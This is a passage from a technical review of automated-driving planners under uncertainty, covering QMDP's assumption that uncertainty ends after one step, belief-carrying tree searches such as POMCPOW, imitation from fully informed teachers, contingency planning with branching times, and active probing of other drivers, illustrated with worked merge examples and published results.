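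The most direct comparison is with camera recordings of afternoon rush-hour traffic on Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area. IDM fits to 465 of the drivers give a correlation of +0.04 between desired speed and time gap, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If a single number set both, the correlation would be −1, because fast drivers would keep short gaps. In the simulated traffic with partial correlation, it is about −0.73. The strongest correlation among the five fitted parameters is +0.25, between desired speed and standstill distance. On an aggressiveness scale this correlation would be negative, because fast drivers would stop closer to the car ahead.

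The same fits can be used to test roughly how much of the difference between drivers a few underlying traits could explain. The two strongest common factors account for 50% of the variation in the five parameters. Two factors would account for 40% if the parameters were unrelated, and one factor would account for all of it if aggressiveness alone determined all five parameters.

By these numbers, the I-80 drivers are much closer to the independent traffic. But errors in the fitted parameters can hide a real correlation. Rush-hour recordings contain little information about drivers' desired speeds, and random errors weaken any measured correlation. The errors may also be correlated. When Zhang and Sun fitted the IDM to individual drivers on German motorways, they found that the uncertainties in a single driver's desired speed and time gap were strongly positively correlated. A higher desired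 speed with a longer gap fits the same motion about equally well. Across many drivers, such errors would push the measured correlation upwards and could cancel part of a real negative one.

For one driver, Zhang and Sun's four methods of individual fitting give desired speeds of 29.6, 18.9, 15.7 and 15.6 m/s, while the time gap stays between 2.5 and 2.8 s. The time gap is fairly well established for this driver, but the desired speed depends mostly on the statistical method. A correlation between the two calculated from such estimates cannot be very reliable.

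*NOVA* (2026) provides better evidence for a single scale. It fits a car-following model separately to 3,050 drivers, estimating how strongly each driver matches the speed of the car ahead and a stand-in for their reaction time. The strength of the response accounts for nearly all of the variation between drivers, so the paper treats driver personality as essentially one-dimensional. Reaction time is statistically independent of response strength.

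This supports the idea that drivers differ along one main scale in how strongly they respond. It gives weaker support to the filter in the lane-change studies, which has to infer a driver's preferred gap from their cruising speed, because a fit with only response strength and reaction time cannot show whether fast drivers keep short gaps. In *NOVA*, the effect of aggressiveness is also largest when traffic is moving between congestion and free flow (coefficient 0.218) and smaller on the highway (0.132). A planner on a freely flowing freeway would therefore observe drivers when their style shows less.

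Differences between roads can also look like differences between drivers. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) fitted the IDM to more than ten million four-second stretches of car-following, about six million of them with a human driver in the following car. Among humans following humans, the distribution of the comfortable braking rate had two peaks. These were closely related to two of the data sources, which come from different driving environments, so they are not necessarily evidence of two types of driver. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli conclude that fitted parameters reflect the operating environment as well as the driver's behaviour.

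Pooling data from different roads can make unrelated driving habits look correlated. Suppose that conditions on one road lead drivers to travel fast and brake gently, while conditions on another lead them to travel slowly and brake hard. The combined recordings would show a strong correlation between speed and braking, even if the two habits were unrelated among the drivers on each road. A planner that relied on this correlation would draw unsupported conclusions about individual drivers. Measuring each type of road and traffic separately would avoid the problem, but each measurement would need enough driving per person to identify the parameters, and four seconds is far too short.

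Lyu and colleagues also found that automated cars, a large group of vehicles, do not fit on the timid-to-aggressive scale. When following another vehicle, they had higher desired speeds than human drivers, which is aggressive, but also lower maximum accelerations, gentler comfortable braking and generally longer time gaps, which are timid. From such a car's high cruising speed, a one-parameter filter would infer an aggressive driver with a short time gap, and the planner would predict that the car will tolerate a smaller gap than it actually will. As more of the surrounding traffic becomes automated, a filter that estimates the parameters separately, and a planner that can handle the resulting wider belief, should become more useful.

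## What QMDP wrongly assumes about future knowledge

When the filter is uncertain about a driver's preferred gap, QMDP averages over the possible drivers only for the car's next action. For every later action, it assumes that the car knows exactly which driver it is dealing with. In the lane-change study, QMDP therefore assumes that the hidden parameters of up to nine drivers all become known within 0.75 s.

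### The problem that QMDP solves exactly

Imagine a version of the lane change in which the car chooses one action with its current belief, and a roadside announcer then reads out the parameters of every nearby driver. From that point on, the car faces an ordinary MDP. The most it can expect from action a is

E[R(s, a) + γ · V_MDP(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and V_MDP is the value of the best policy when the state is known. This is the average of Q_MDP(s, a) over the belief, so QMDP is the optimal method for the imagined problem.

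On a real road there is no announcer, and the car starts the next step with an updated belief b′. If V* is the best value that any planner can achieve from a belief, the true value of action a is E[R(s, a) + γ · V*(b′)]. Subtracting one from the other gives

QMDP's value of a − true value of a = γ · E[V_MDP(s′) − V*(b′)].

The right-hand side is how much the announcement would benefit the car after it takes action a. If this benefit is the same for every action, QMDP overestimates every action's value but still ranks the actions correctly. If the benefit differs between actions, the ranking can be wrong. The benefit is large for an action that puts off a decision without helping the car learn about the driver, and zero for an action that reveals the driver's parameters by itself. QMDP therefore overrates plans that rely on knowledge the car will not have. It also gives an action no credit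 for what the car learns from it, because it assumes the car will learn the driver's parameters whatever it does.

The same reasoning puts three values in order, as Ross and colleagues list them:

V*(b) ≤ V_QMDP(b) ≤ V_MDP(b).

V_QMDP is the best value when the announcement comes after the first action, and V_MDP the best value when it comes before. An earlier announcement cannot hurt, because the car can always ignore it and drive as it would have done without it. Any plan that works on the real road is therefore available in the imagined problem too, and any plan for the imagined problem is available to a car that knows everything from the start. The second inequality also follows from algebra, since

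max over a of E[Q_MDP(s, a)] ≤ E[max over a of Q_MDP(s, a)].

The left side has to use one action for all the possible drivers, while the right side can use a different action for each.

The planner predicts a value of V_QMDP but achieves at most V* on the road. The omniscient planner achieves V_MDP on average.

Ross and colleagues also describe a tighter estimate, the fast informed bound, which partly accounts for what the planner will be unable to see by including the uncertainty that arises between one step and the next. The lane-change model has no such uncertainty, because the car measures every position exactly and the drivers' parameters never change. The bound's formula therefore gives exactly QMDP's values for that model, so using it would not help there.

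### Holding position or edging over

In the same 40 m merge, with a safety weight of 2, the filter gives 70% to the normal driver and 30% to the timid one. Cutting in is worth 1 ahead of the normal driver and −1 ahead of the timid one, or 0.4 on average. A larger gap further back is worth 0.8 with either driver.

The car now has two more options, again with invented values. It can hold its position for another step and watch the follower, who is cruising and so reveals nothing about the driver's type. Or it can edge towards the lane line and watch how the follower reacts. Edging over has a penalty of 0.05 and, in this example, always reveals the driver's type.

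QMDP assumes that the car will know the driver's type one step later in either case. The car would then cut in ahead of a normal driver or take the larger gap if the driver is timid, for an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94.

| Action | QMDP's value | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in now | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Take the larger gap | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hold and watch | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Edge over and watch | 0.89 | 0.89 |

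QMDP chooses to hold. A step later, the car has no more information than before, and if it then picks one of the two gaps, it gets 0.8 at best. Edging over then would be worth 0.89, no more than edging over immediately, but QMDP won't do it because it repeats the same calculation and holds again.

The penalty for edging over hardly affects the choice. If it were 0.001 instead of 0.05, QMDP would value edging over at 0.939, still below the 0.94 for holding. QMDP would make the same error in a car that could not edge over at all, because it values taking the larger gap at only 0.80. It keeps putting off a good gap because it assumes it will get information that never arrives.

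### How the stalemate ends

While the car holds, it uses up road, and the larger gap becomes less valuable because there is less time to reach the left lane afterwards. The table ignores the small loss within a single step:

| Value of the larger gap | Cut in now | Hold, according to QMDP | Edge over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
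| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

QMDP holds in every row. When there is no room left to hold, it has to choose between the two gaps, and if the larger one is by then worth less than 0.4, the car cuts into the smaller one. This has the same 30% chance of a hard brake that QMDP avoided at the start and is worth 0.4, whereas edging over would have been worth 0.89.

In real traffic, chance events would often break the stalemate sooner. The follower might draw level with the car or have to react to a slower vehicle in front, and either event would give the filter some evidence about the driver's preferred gap.

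QMDP would be right to hold if watching alone revealed the driver's type. Holding would then really be worth 0.94, and a car that edged over would pay 0.05 for something it could have had for free. Between the two extremes, suppose that a step of holding costs 0.01 in lost road and reveals the type with probability q. Holding once, and edging over if the type is still unclear, is worth

0.94q + 0.89(1 − q) − 0.01,

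which beats edging over at once if q is above 20%. So whether QMDP's patience pays depends on how much the car can learn from ordinary driving, and therefore on how closely a driver's hidden parameters are linked to their cruising speed.

### Carrying the belief into the search

POMCPOW, the tree search that did best among the realistic planners in the 2020 lane-change study, drops QMDP's assumption that uncertainty disappears after the first action. Each simulation starts as in QMDP's tree search, by drawing one complete set of drivers from the filter's belief. POMCPOW then picks an action, simulates the next state, and simulates what the sensors would measure in that state.

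The search allows only a limited number of different measurements after each action. Once it has reached the limit, each simulation reuses an earlier measurement, chosen in proportion to how often it has come up. The simulation adds its own state to the collection stored at that point of the tree, with a weight equal to the probability of the measurement given that state. It then draws a state from the collection with probability proportional to its weight and continues from there.

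Because of that last draw, a simulation can arrive with a timid driver and continue with a normal one, if both fit the measurement. The values of the next actions are therefore averages over the drivers the car might still face, and the search has to choose one action for all of them. After the car holds, both types of driver fit the measured speed equally well, so the collection stays at 70% normal and 30% timid, and the search finds that neither gap is worth more than 0.8.

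After the car edges over, the follower's reaction helps separate the two types, even if it is not conclusive. Suppose a timid driver eases off 90% of the time and a normal driver 10% of the time. If the follower eases off, the probability that they are timid rises from 30% to 79%, cutting in is worth −0.59, and the car takes the larger gap. If the follower does not ease off, that probability falls to under 5%, and cutting in is worth 0.91. Edging over is then worth 0.82 after subtracting its penalty, which is still better than settling for the larger gap.

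POMCP lacks this step, which is why its behaviour approaches that of QMDP in the lane change. Sunberg and Kochenderfer point out that DESPOT and ABT, another popular tree search, have the same weakness. So a planner designed to carry the belief forward can still behave much like QMDP.

Weighting requires a formula for the probability of each measurement, while POMCP and DESPOT need only a simulator that produces measurements. Sunberg and Kochenderfer argue that this is a modest requirement, because a standard particle filter needs the same formula.

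How many states does the search have to keep at each point? Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, prove that planning with C weighted states can come as close as desired to the true POMDP values. The probability of missing the desired accuracy shrinks in proportion to

C^D · exp(−t·C),

where D is the number of steps the planner looks ahead and t is a constant that depends on the problem and the accuracy. The size of the state space does not appear directly, which is good news for a freeway with nine drivers. But the factor C^D grows very quickly with the planning depth, and the lane-change planners look up to 40 steps ahead. Lim and colleagues also say that extending the analysis to POMCPOW itself would probably take further assumptions. For driving, the case for carrying the belief forward therefore rests mostly on experiments.

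### Where the assumption is costly, and where it is harmless

Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared the planners on several simulated problems, with one second of computation per step. These are the average rewards, whose scales differ from problem to problem:

| Problem | QMDP | POMCP, adapted | DESPOT | POMCPOW | PFT-DPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark | −6.4 | −7.3 | −6.8 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| Sub Hunt | 28.0 | 28.3 | 26.8 | 69.2 | 77.4 |
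| Laser Tag | −10.5 | −10.6 | −8.9 | −10.3 | −11.1 |
| Multilane driving | not tested | 29.6 | 36.0 | 30.9 | 21.4 |

PFT-DPW is closely related to POMCPOW. It stores a fixed number of weighted states, usually 20, at each node of the search tree, whereas POMCPOW stores more states at the nodes it visits more often.

Light Dark is a minimal version of the merge stalemate. An agent on a line of numbered cells has to stop at cell 0. Stopping there earns 100, stopping anywhere else loses 100, and each step loses 1. The agent measures its position with an error whose standard deviation equals its distance from cell 10, so the measurement is exact at cell 10 but typically off by about ten cells near cell 0.

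A good planner walks to the light first and then to the goal. QMDP goes straight to the goal, because it assumes that the agent will know its position after the next step, wherever it is. Once there, it keeps taking steps instead of stopping. If the agent is at cell 0 with probability p, stopping is worth 200p − 100. QMDP values another step at about 98, since it assumes the agent will then know where it is and collect the 100 a step or two later. QMDP therefore stops only when p exceeds about 99%. Reaching that certainty from cell 0 would require more than 2,500 independent measurements, each taking a step.

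In Sub Hunt, a submarine tracks an enemy that is heading for an unknown edge of a 20 by 20 grid. Its passive sonar reaches three cells. An active ping finds the enemy at any distance but reveals the submarine, which cuts the chance of a successful attack to 60%. A ping is therefore a probe with a drawback, like edging towards the lane line. Planners that account for the benefit of pinging score more than twice as much as QMDP.

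The later experiments by Lim and colleagues had similar results. QMDP scored 3.3 on Light Dark and 28.0 on Sub Hunt, against 60.6 and 73.5 for POMCPOW. On Laser Tag, where a robot chases another and gets laser readings at every step, the two again scored almost the same.

The multilane problem is an earlier version of the freeway task with the 1,000 m limit. Sunberg and Kochenderfer did not run QMDP on it, but the adapted POMCP, which tends towards the same policy, scored within the margin of error of POMCPOW. DESPOT, which also has a QMDP-like tendency, beat both. They conclude that QMDP is adequate here because the problem has no actions that give up reward to gather information. The car learns enough by watching, and searching deeper helps more than keeping detailed beliefs.

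That is hard to reconcile with POMCPOW's clear lead over QMDP in the independent traffic of the 2020 study. But the lead disappeared under full correlation, so whether QMDP is adequate depends on how much the planner can infer from the traffic. The computing budget may also matter, since the 2020 study fixed the number of simulations and the earlier one fixed the time.

The available actions also matter. The simulated car in the 2020 study cannot probe by drifting gently towards the lane line, because it cannot reverse a lane change once it has started. It has few ways to gather information, so most of POMCPOW's lead in independent traffic probably came from not counting on knowledge it would never get. These simulations don't show how much a car would gain from being able to probe.

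### Pedestrians behind parked cars

When a car drives past a parked van on a city street, the hidden quantity may be whether a pedestrian is behind the van. At 50 km/h, the car needs 24 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². If the planner decides every 0.2 s, the car covers 2.8 m between decisions.

QMDP assumes that the car will see any hidden pedestrian after those 2.8 m. At 30 m from the crossing point, that would still leave enough room, so QMDP does not slow the car for someone who may already be standing there. The car starts to slow at about 27 m, when waiting until the next step to find out would be too late. A planner that accounts for the van blocking the view for longer would slow down earlier and more gently.

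Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, built a QMDP planner for this kind of street and tested it in simulation on scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme. One scenario has a child stepping out from behind an obstacle. They added three cases in which the car does not need to brake, including the same obstacle with nobody behind it. They compared the planner with an automatic emergency brake, and with a combination of the two:

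| System | Collisions | Emergency brakes | Mean speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake alone | 3 | 24 | 43.5 |
| QMDP planner | 0 | 0 | 30.2 |
| Both | 0 | 4 | 32.7 |

The planner slowed down beside the obstacle whether or not there was a pedestrian. This may seem surprising, because QMDP assumes the state will be fully known a moment later. Part of the reason is that QMDP averages the value of each action over the possible states. In some of those states, a pedestrian is so close that driving fast is dangerous even if the car learns of them at the next step.

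The other part lies in the model, where Schratter and colleagues include a probability that a pedestrian appears at each step. QMDP assumes away uncertainty about the present state but keeps all the randomness of the future, so it still accounts for a pedestrian who might appear later. The no-learning planner does something similar when it replaces drivers at every step. Including the appearance probability restores some of the caution that QMDP lacks, but how much depends on the value, which an engineer has to tune. In the tests, a higher probability led to fewer collisions, fewer emergency brakes and a lower speed.

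Schratter and colleagues chose the settings that gave no collisions and the highest mean speed on these same scenarios, so the zeros in the table partly reflect the tuning. They did not test a planner that carries the belief forward. The experiment therefore shows that QMDP can be made safe at an occluded crossing, but not how much the one-step assumption reduced speed.

Their planner also has to deal with several pedestrians. It solves the problem for each one separately and gives every action the lowest of the resulting values, so the most endangered pedestrian decides. Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that such splitting saves an enormous amount of computation but ignores how the encounters affect one another. Their remedy is to keep the cheap values and train a neural network to supply only the correction:

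Q*(s, a) ≈ Q_cheap(s, a) + correction(s, a).

The correction is easier to learn than the whole value function. In *Utility Decomposition for Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, a short account of his doctoral work, Bouton (2018) reports that the correction reduced collisions and made the car's path more efficient at a simulated occluded crosswalk. He solved the small problems with planners that keep a belief about road users the car has not detected. In principle, QMDP's values could also serve as a starting point that takes little compute, provided that the correction could draw on the belief or on past measurements. Otherwise, it could not distinguish a confident belief about the driver from an uncertain one.

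### Copying a teacher that sees everything

Many driving systems do no explicit planning of this kind. A neural network learns to drive from examples, and in simulators the examples often come from a teacher program with access to the full state, including every car's position and speed. The student network has to reproduce the teacher's actions from camera images and other sensor data. Researchers call this learning by cheating.

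*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) notes that a teacher that knows everything has no reason to explore, so its demonstrations contain no exploratory behaviour and a student that only imitates them drives suboptimally. In the merge example, the teacher cuts in ahead of normal drivers, takes the larger gap ahead of timid ones, and never edges over to find out how a driver will respond.

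The student cannot tell the two situations apart, so it learns a mixture of the teacher's actions, which *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls policy averaging. If it reproduces the teacher's frequencies, it cuts in 70% of the time whatever the driver's type, and its expected value is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52. If it always takes the teacher's most common action, it cuts in every time, and its expected value is 0.4. QMDP at least averages the values rather than the actions, so it would never cut in at these odds while the larger gap was still worth 0.8. The student would learn the same thing whether the penalty for a hard brake were 2 or 200, as long as the teacher's choices stayed the same.

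*IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark for this problem in driving, illustrates it with a maze. A student with a partial view that copied a teacher with a full view did not learn to explore and ended up with a poor policy. When teacher and student had the same view, whether full or partial, the student quickly learned the best policy for that view. The poor policy therefore came more from the mismatch between their views than from the partial view itself.

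One remedy is to withhold from the teacher information that the student lacks. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) changed a rule-based teacher in the CARLA driving simulator so that it ignored road users outside the student's camera view. The modified teacher also drove more slowly at night and in heavy rain, braked for nearby hazards without relying on exact speeds, and left more room for oncoming traffic when turning across it. It drove as well as before, but a student trained on the same amount of its data scored 34.1 instead of 22.5 on Longest6 v2, a benchmark of 36 long routes whose score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. On Bench2Drive, which uses short routes, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9.

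These figures cover all the changes together, so they do not separate the effect of the restricted view from that of the wider margins. The new teacher also follows fixed cautious rules. It gives the student a useful example of how to drive when unsure, but none of its rules make it move the car to see more.

Another approach lets the student learn from rewards as well as from the teacher, with a weight that sets how strongly the teacher guides the student. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, May 2026) studied a new version that raises this weight when the student is uncertain and lowers it when the student is confident. Five small networks predicted the next observation, and their disagreement served as the measure of uncertainty.

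The tests used a simulated highway with other vehicles randomly hidden from the student. When half of the vehicles were hidden at each step, the results over three training runs were as follows:

| Teacher's influence | Mean return | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 61.7 |
| Adapted to the student's uncertainty | 89.2 | 72.5 |
| Constant, very weak | 96.2 | 55.6 |
| Constant, stronger | 105.6 | 74.7 |
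| Fading steadily to almost nothing | 116.5 | 103.3 |

The adaptive method did worse than a simple schedule that ignored uncertainty. Haklidir's explanation is that a hidden vehicle appeared as zeros in both the five networks' input and the observation they had to predict, so their predictions agreed, as if the road were empty. The teacher's weight fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps. Haklidir calls this observability blindness and proposes training the networks to predict the full state instead, but has not tested the idea. With fewer vehicles hidden, the adaptive method looked better than the constant weights, though most of those results come from a single run each. Even three runs are few, given that returns with the stronger constant weight ranged from 74.7 to 131.1.

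Fading out the teacher does not remove the deeper problem. Even with the copying switched off entirely, the student would still be trained as if it would know the full state at the next step, because it learns to choose actions with a high Q(s, a). The network that supplies Q sees the full state and learns from what the teacher would do next, so its output is the value of acting now if a fully informed driver takes over at the next step. A student that maximises the average of this value over all the situations that look alike to it is following the QMDP rule, apart from a small bonus for varied behaviour.

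Haklidir's highway simulation would not have exposed this flaw, because it makes a new choice at every step of which vehicles to hide, and the student sees the last three observations. With half of the vehicles hidden each time, a given vehicle has a 12.5% chance of being missing from all three. The student soon learns where almost every vehicle is without acting to find out, so QMDP's assumption is nearly true in this simulation. A van that blocks the view for several seconds, or a driver whose preferred gap stays unknown until another car pulls in front, would be a harder test.

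## Planners that model how uncertainty will shrink

QMDP assumes that all uncertainty ends after one step. A planner can instead estimate when it will end and plan for the time before and after. This approach, called contingency planning, produces a tree-shaped plan. The trunk is one sequence of actions that the car carries out whatever the other road users intend, and each branch continues it for one possible intention. The step at which the trunk splits is the branching time.

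### One scale for several planners

*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) shows that several existing planners differ mainly in their branching time, t_b. The paper's own planner uses the current belief before t_b. From t_b on, each branch of its plan treats one hypothesis as certain, so the first t_b − 1 actions must be the same under every hypothesis. The planner looks 5 s ahead in 25 steps of 0.2 s.

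| Branching time | Shared actions | Assumption about the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | It is already over, so the planner commits to one hypothesis, usually the most probable |
| 2 | One | It ends after one step |
| 3 to 24 | Several | It ends part of the way through the plan |
| 25 | All | It lasts for the whole plan |

With a branching time of 2, the planner chooses one action for all the hypotheses, weights their costs by the belief, and assumes certainty from the next step on, as QMDP does. In *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026) design a driving planner around this similarity. They set the branching time to the interval between two planning cycles, so the car only carries out the trunk. They note that such a planner, like QMDP, cannot seek information.

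The two methods can still make different decisions, because both of these contingency planners treat safety as a constraint. The trunk has to be safe under every hypothesis in the belief, however improbable, and the probabilities affect only the costs. QMDP instead multiplies the penalty for an unsafe event by its probability. In the 40 m merge, suppose the filter assigns 99% probability to the follower being a normal driver and 1% to it being a timid one. With a safety weight of 2, QMDP values merging at 0.98 and waiting at 0.80, so it merges. A planner that forbids any braking harder than 4 m/s² waits as long as the belief includes the timid driver.

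QMDP's known-state values account for random noise and later decisions, while Peters and colleagues compute one fixed path per hypothesis and rely on replanning to correct it. But they model the other person as someone with goals who adapts to the car. The solution is an equilibrium, in which neither the car nor any version of the other person could do better by changing only their own path.

### A pedestrian in the middle of the road

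In the main example, a car approaches a jaywalking pedestrian who may be heading for the left or the right side of the road. The car must pass behind the pedestrian, never between them and the side they want to reach.

Suppose both sides are equally likely. With a branching time of 1, the planner has a good path for each case but must pick one. If it picks the path for a pedestrian going left, the car is on a collision course with 50% probability. With a branching time of 25, one path has to be safe in both cases for the full 5 s, so both sides of the road count as blocked and the car brakes hard. With a branching time in between, the car can keep moving for a moment, because it only needs a trunk from which it can still pass on either side. When the belief favours one side, the trunk shifts towards the path for that case but still allows a safe path for the other.

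Peters and colleagues computed plans for 70 starting positions of the pedestrian. Plans with a branching time of 5 had a lower average cost than plans with a branching time of 25. The costs were especially low when the pedestrian started near the middle, because whichever way the pedestrian went, the road would be clear by the time the car arrived.

### Estimating when the answer will come

An engineer has to choose the branching time or have the planner estimate it. Peters and colleagues estimate it from the entropy of the belief, a measure of uncertainty that, for two hypotheses, is 1 at even odds and 0 at certainty. For each hypothesis, they take the pedestrian's predicted path from the previous plan and treat the points along it as future measurements. They update the belief with these points until the entropy falls to 0.25, which for two hypotheses means about 96% certainty. The branching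 time is the latest time step at which this happens across all the hypotheses.

As an invented example, suppose that the two predicted paths move apart by 0.4 m per step and that measured positions scatter around the path with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Starting from even odds, the probability of the correct hypothesis reaches 58% after one step, 83% after two and 99% after three, so the planner predicts that little uncertainty will remain after 0.6 s. With a standard deviation of 1 m, reaching 99% takes five steps.

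This estimate would also help in the merge where QMDP kept holding instead of taking the larger gap, worth 0.80. If each step of holding lowers the value by 0.01 by using up road, a planner that expects to learn the driver's type after n steps values holding at 0.94 − 0.01n, which is better than the larger gap for any n below 14. But the follower is cruising, so the predicted measurements are the same for both driver types and the entropy never falls. A planner with the right branching time therefore takes the larger gap at once. It still misses the better option of edging over, unless its estimate accounts for edging over revealing the driver's type sooner.

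*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes other ways to choose the branching time. Some planners branch once the predicted futures have moved far enough apart. Others compute the last moment at which the car can still respond safely to every future. That moment limits how long the car can wait, but does not depend on when the uncertainty will end. A more recent approach optimises the branching time together with the path. Branching before the uncertainty has ended is unsafe, while branching too late makes the car leave room for incompatible futures longer than necessary.

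### How the planners performed

Peters and colleagues ran closed-loop tests, in which the car replans at every step. They simulated 6 s of driving from 70 starting positions in each of two scenarios. One was the jaywalking pedestrian. In the other, the car was to overtake a human driver who was behind slow traffic and might change lanes. The planners started with no information about which intention was correct, and the tests used five levels of randomness in people's movements.

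The planner that committed to the most probable hypothesis and the one that assumed other road users would hold their velocity failed much more often than the planners that kept several hypotheses. All the other planners failed in less than 1% of runs at every level of randomness. In one run, early measurements favoured the wrong hypothesis. The committed planner acted on it and hit the pedestrian, while the planner that expected permanent uncertainty braked, then sped up only once the pedestrian's goal was clear.

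The planner with an estimated branching time had lower costs than both the planner that expected permanent uncertainty and the one with a branching time of 2, whose assumption is the closest to QMDP's. The planner with a branching time of 2 was also safe, so assuming certainty after one step reduced efficiency but not safety in these tests. It probably stayed safe largely because of the constraint on the trunk and because pedestrians show where they are going by walking. An "oracle" planner, given the branching time worked out in hindsight, did better still, so a more accurate estimate would be useful.

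These tests favoured the planner because the simulated people followed the same kind of game model that the planner used to predict them, and their true intention was always among its hypotheses.

### A branching time for each road user

One pedestrian may show their intention a second or two before another, so a single branching time is too late for one or too early for the other. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) gives each pedestrian a separate branching time.

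Two pedestrians with two possible goals each make four scenarios. The planner ranks the pedestrians by when it predicts it can identify their goals. All four scenarios share one path until the predicted time for the first pedestrian. They then split into two pairs, and the scenarios in each pair share a path until the predicted time for the second pedestrian. This second branching time can differ between the pairs, because the second pedestrian may reveal their goal sooner in one case than in the other. The planner estimates each time by extending the entropy rule of Peters and colleagues.

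The planner solves the four scenarios in parallel. After each round, it averages the paths that must agree and adds a growing penalty for deviating from the average. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, so the paths may not fully agree.

Lechardoy and colleagues tested the method on the jaywalking problem with a second pedestrian, who started moving 1.2 to 2 s late. They ran each method on the same 100 random cases, with the same starting positions, goals and noise. A run succeeded if the car passed both pedestrians safely within 6 s.

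| | One branching time | One for each pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 66% | 94% |
| Mean solving time per step (s) | 1.72 | 0.46 |

Both methods succeeded in 62 cases, the new method alone in 32, and the old one alone in 4. In those 62 cases, the new method's cost was 15% lower and its control inputs varied 26% less. Most failures occurred when the pedestrians were close together and the second one moved late. In some, the car stopped and found no way past, and in others the solver had not converged and the car violated the safety distance.

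In a highway test with 16 scenarios and four drivers whose behaviour was uncertain, the method with several branching times completed the overtaking manoeuvre and the method with a single branching time did not. However, this was one demonstration, and the branching times were preset.

### Choosing an action for what it will reveal

In all these plans, the planner takes as given the time when the uncertainty ends. In dual control, an action also serves to reduce uncertainty, and such an action is called a probe. There are two main ways to make a planner probe.

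An explicit method adds a reward for information:

cost = task cost − w · (entropy now − entropy after the action),

where w sets how much a reduction in uncertainty is worth. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, had an automated car nudge into a human driver's lane to test their driving style. In simulation and in a user study, this estimated people's style significantly better than passive observation. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) also uses a weighted entropy term, which covers both what other drivers intend and how they will carry it out.

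Choosing w is difficult. In the merge with a 70% normal and 30% timid follower, QMDP valued holding at 0.94 and edging over at 0.89. The belief has an entropy of 0.88, and edging over removes all of it, so any w above 0.057 makes the planner edge over, which is the right choice. If the gap is instead 46 m, merging is worth 1 with either driver, and edging over first lowers this to 0.95. The same w still makes the planner edge over first, although learning which driver it faces would not change what it should do.

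An implicit method has no separate reward for gathering information. It updates the belief within the plan and computes the value of acting on what the car will have learned. In the 40 m merge, learning the driver's type raises the best available value by 0.14, from 0.80 to 0.94, which justifies giving up 0.05 to get the information. At 46 m the information adds no value, so the planner merges immediately. POMCPOW is also an implicit method.

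### Hu and Fisac's planner

*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) applies the implicit approach to continuous steering and acceleration, where a tree search over a few fixed actions is less suitable. The planner builds a tree of possible futures, each with a sampled driver type and reaction. During the first few steps, it updates the belief along every branch, and the sampled reactions and their probabilities change with the car's planned actions. The optimiser can therefore find that moving closer to another driver now will narrow the belief and allow a better path later. After these steps the branches continue without splitting, because the tree would otherwise grow exponentially.

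In the main test, the car had to overtake a human driver who might prefer the left or right lane and might be attentive or distracted. Hu and Fisac compared five planners: their own, one with an explicit, tuned entropy reward, one with a similar tree but no belief updates from future observations, a certainty-equivalent one, and one that infers which equilibrium the other driver is following and adapts to it. They ran each planner with several settings, such as different collision-avoidance weights and acceleration limits, for 100 trials per setting. They then plotted collision rate against driving cost to get a trade-off curve for each planner, as in the lane-change studies.

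The two planners that probe had better trade-offs than the three that do not. The implicit planner's collision rate stayed below 15% even at its least cautious setting. The explicit planner also had low collision rates, but always at a higher driving cost than the implicit one. A 15% collision rate would be unacceptable on a road. The planners penalized collisions instead of ruling them out, so the curves can be used to rank the methods but do not indicate how safe a real car would be.

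Two trials show how probing helped. In one, the implicit planner approached the other car along the middle of the road, which gave it a better estimate of the driver's lane preference. When the driver switched preference after 6 s, the planner swerved and avoided a crash, but all three planners that do not probe crashed. In the other, the implicit planner overtook in 6 s, while the equilibrium-inferring planner was still behind after 10 s, although the driver ahead would have made room.

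### How much of the gain comes from probing

*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of planner in a simulated ramp merge with one other car. Half of the other drivers were cautious and yielded, and half were aggressive and did not. Each planner drove 600 times without colliding.

| Planner | Merged ahead | Cost | Computing time per step (s) |
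|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1.0% | 579 | 0.05 |
| Tree, other car does not react | 4.6% | 315 | 0.32 |
| Tree, other car reacts | 24.6% | 110 | 0.43 |
| Explicit probing | 47.3% | 81 | 0.43 |
| Implicit probing | 43.0% | 69 | 1.15 |

The largest fall in cost came from planning for several futures and modelling the other driver's reactions, before probing was added. Probing then nearly doubled the share of merges ahead of the other car. The explicit planner merged ahead slightly more often than the implicit one but at a higher cost, and Qi and colleagues note that the explicit planner may probe unnecessarily.

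The planner that models a reacting car but does not probe gives both driver types equal weight, whatever it observes. Some of the implicit planner's advantage over it may therefore come from using an updated belief, as QMDP also does, rather than from probing. Comparing the implicit planner with one that updates its belief but does not probe would separate the two effects.

### Computing cost

Hu and Fisac measured the average solving time per 0.2 s step on a desktop computer:

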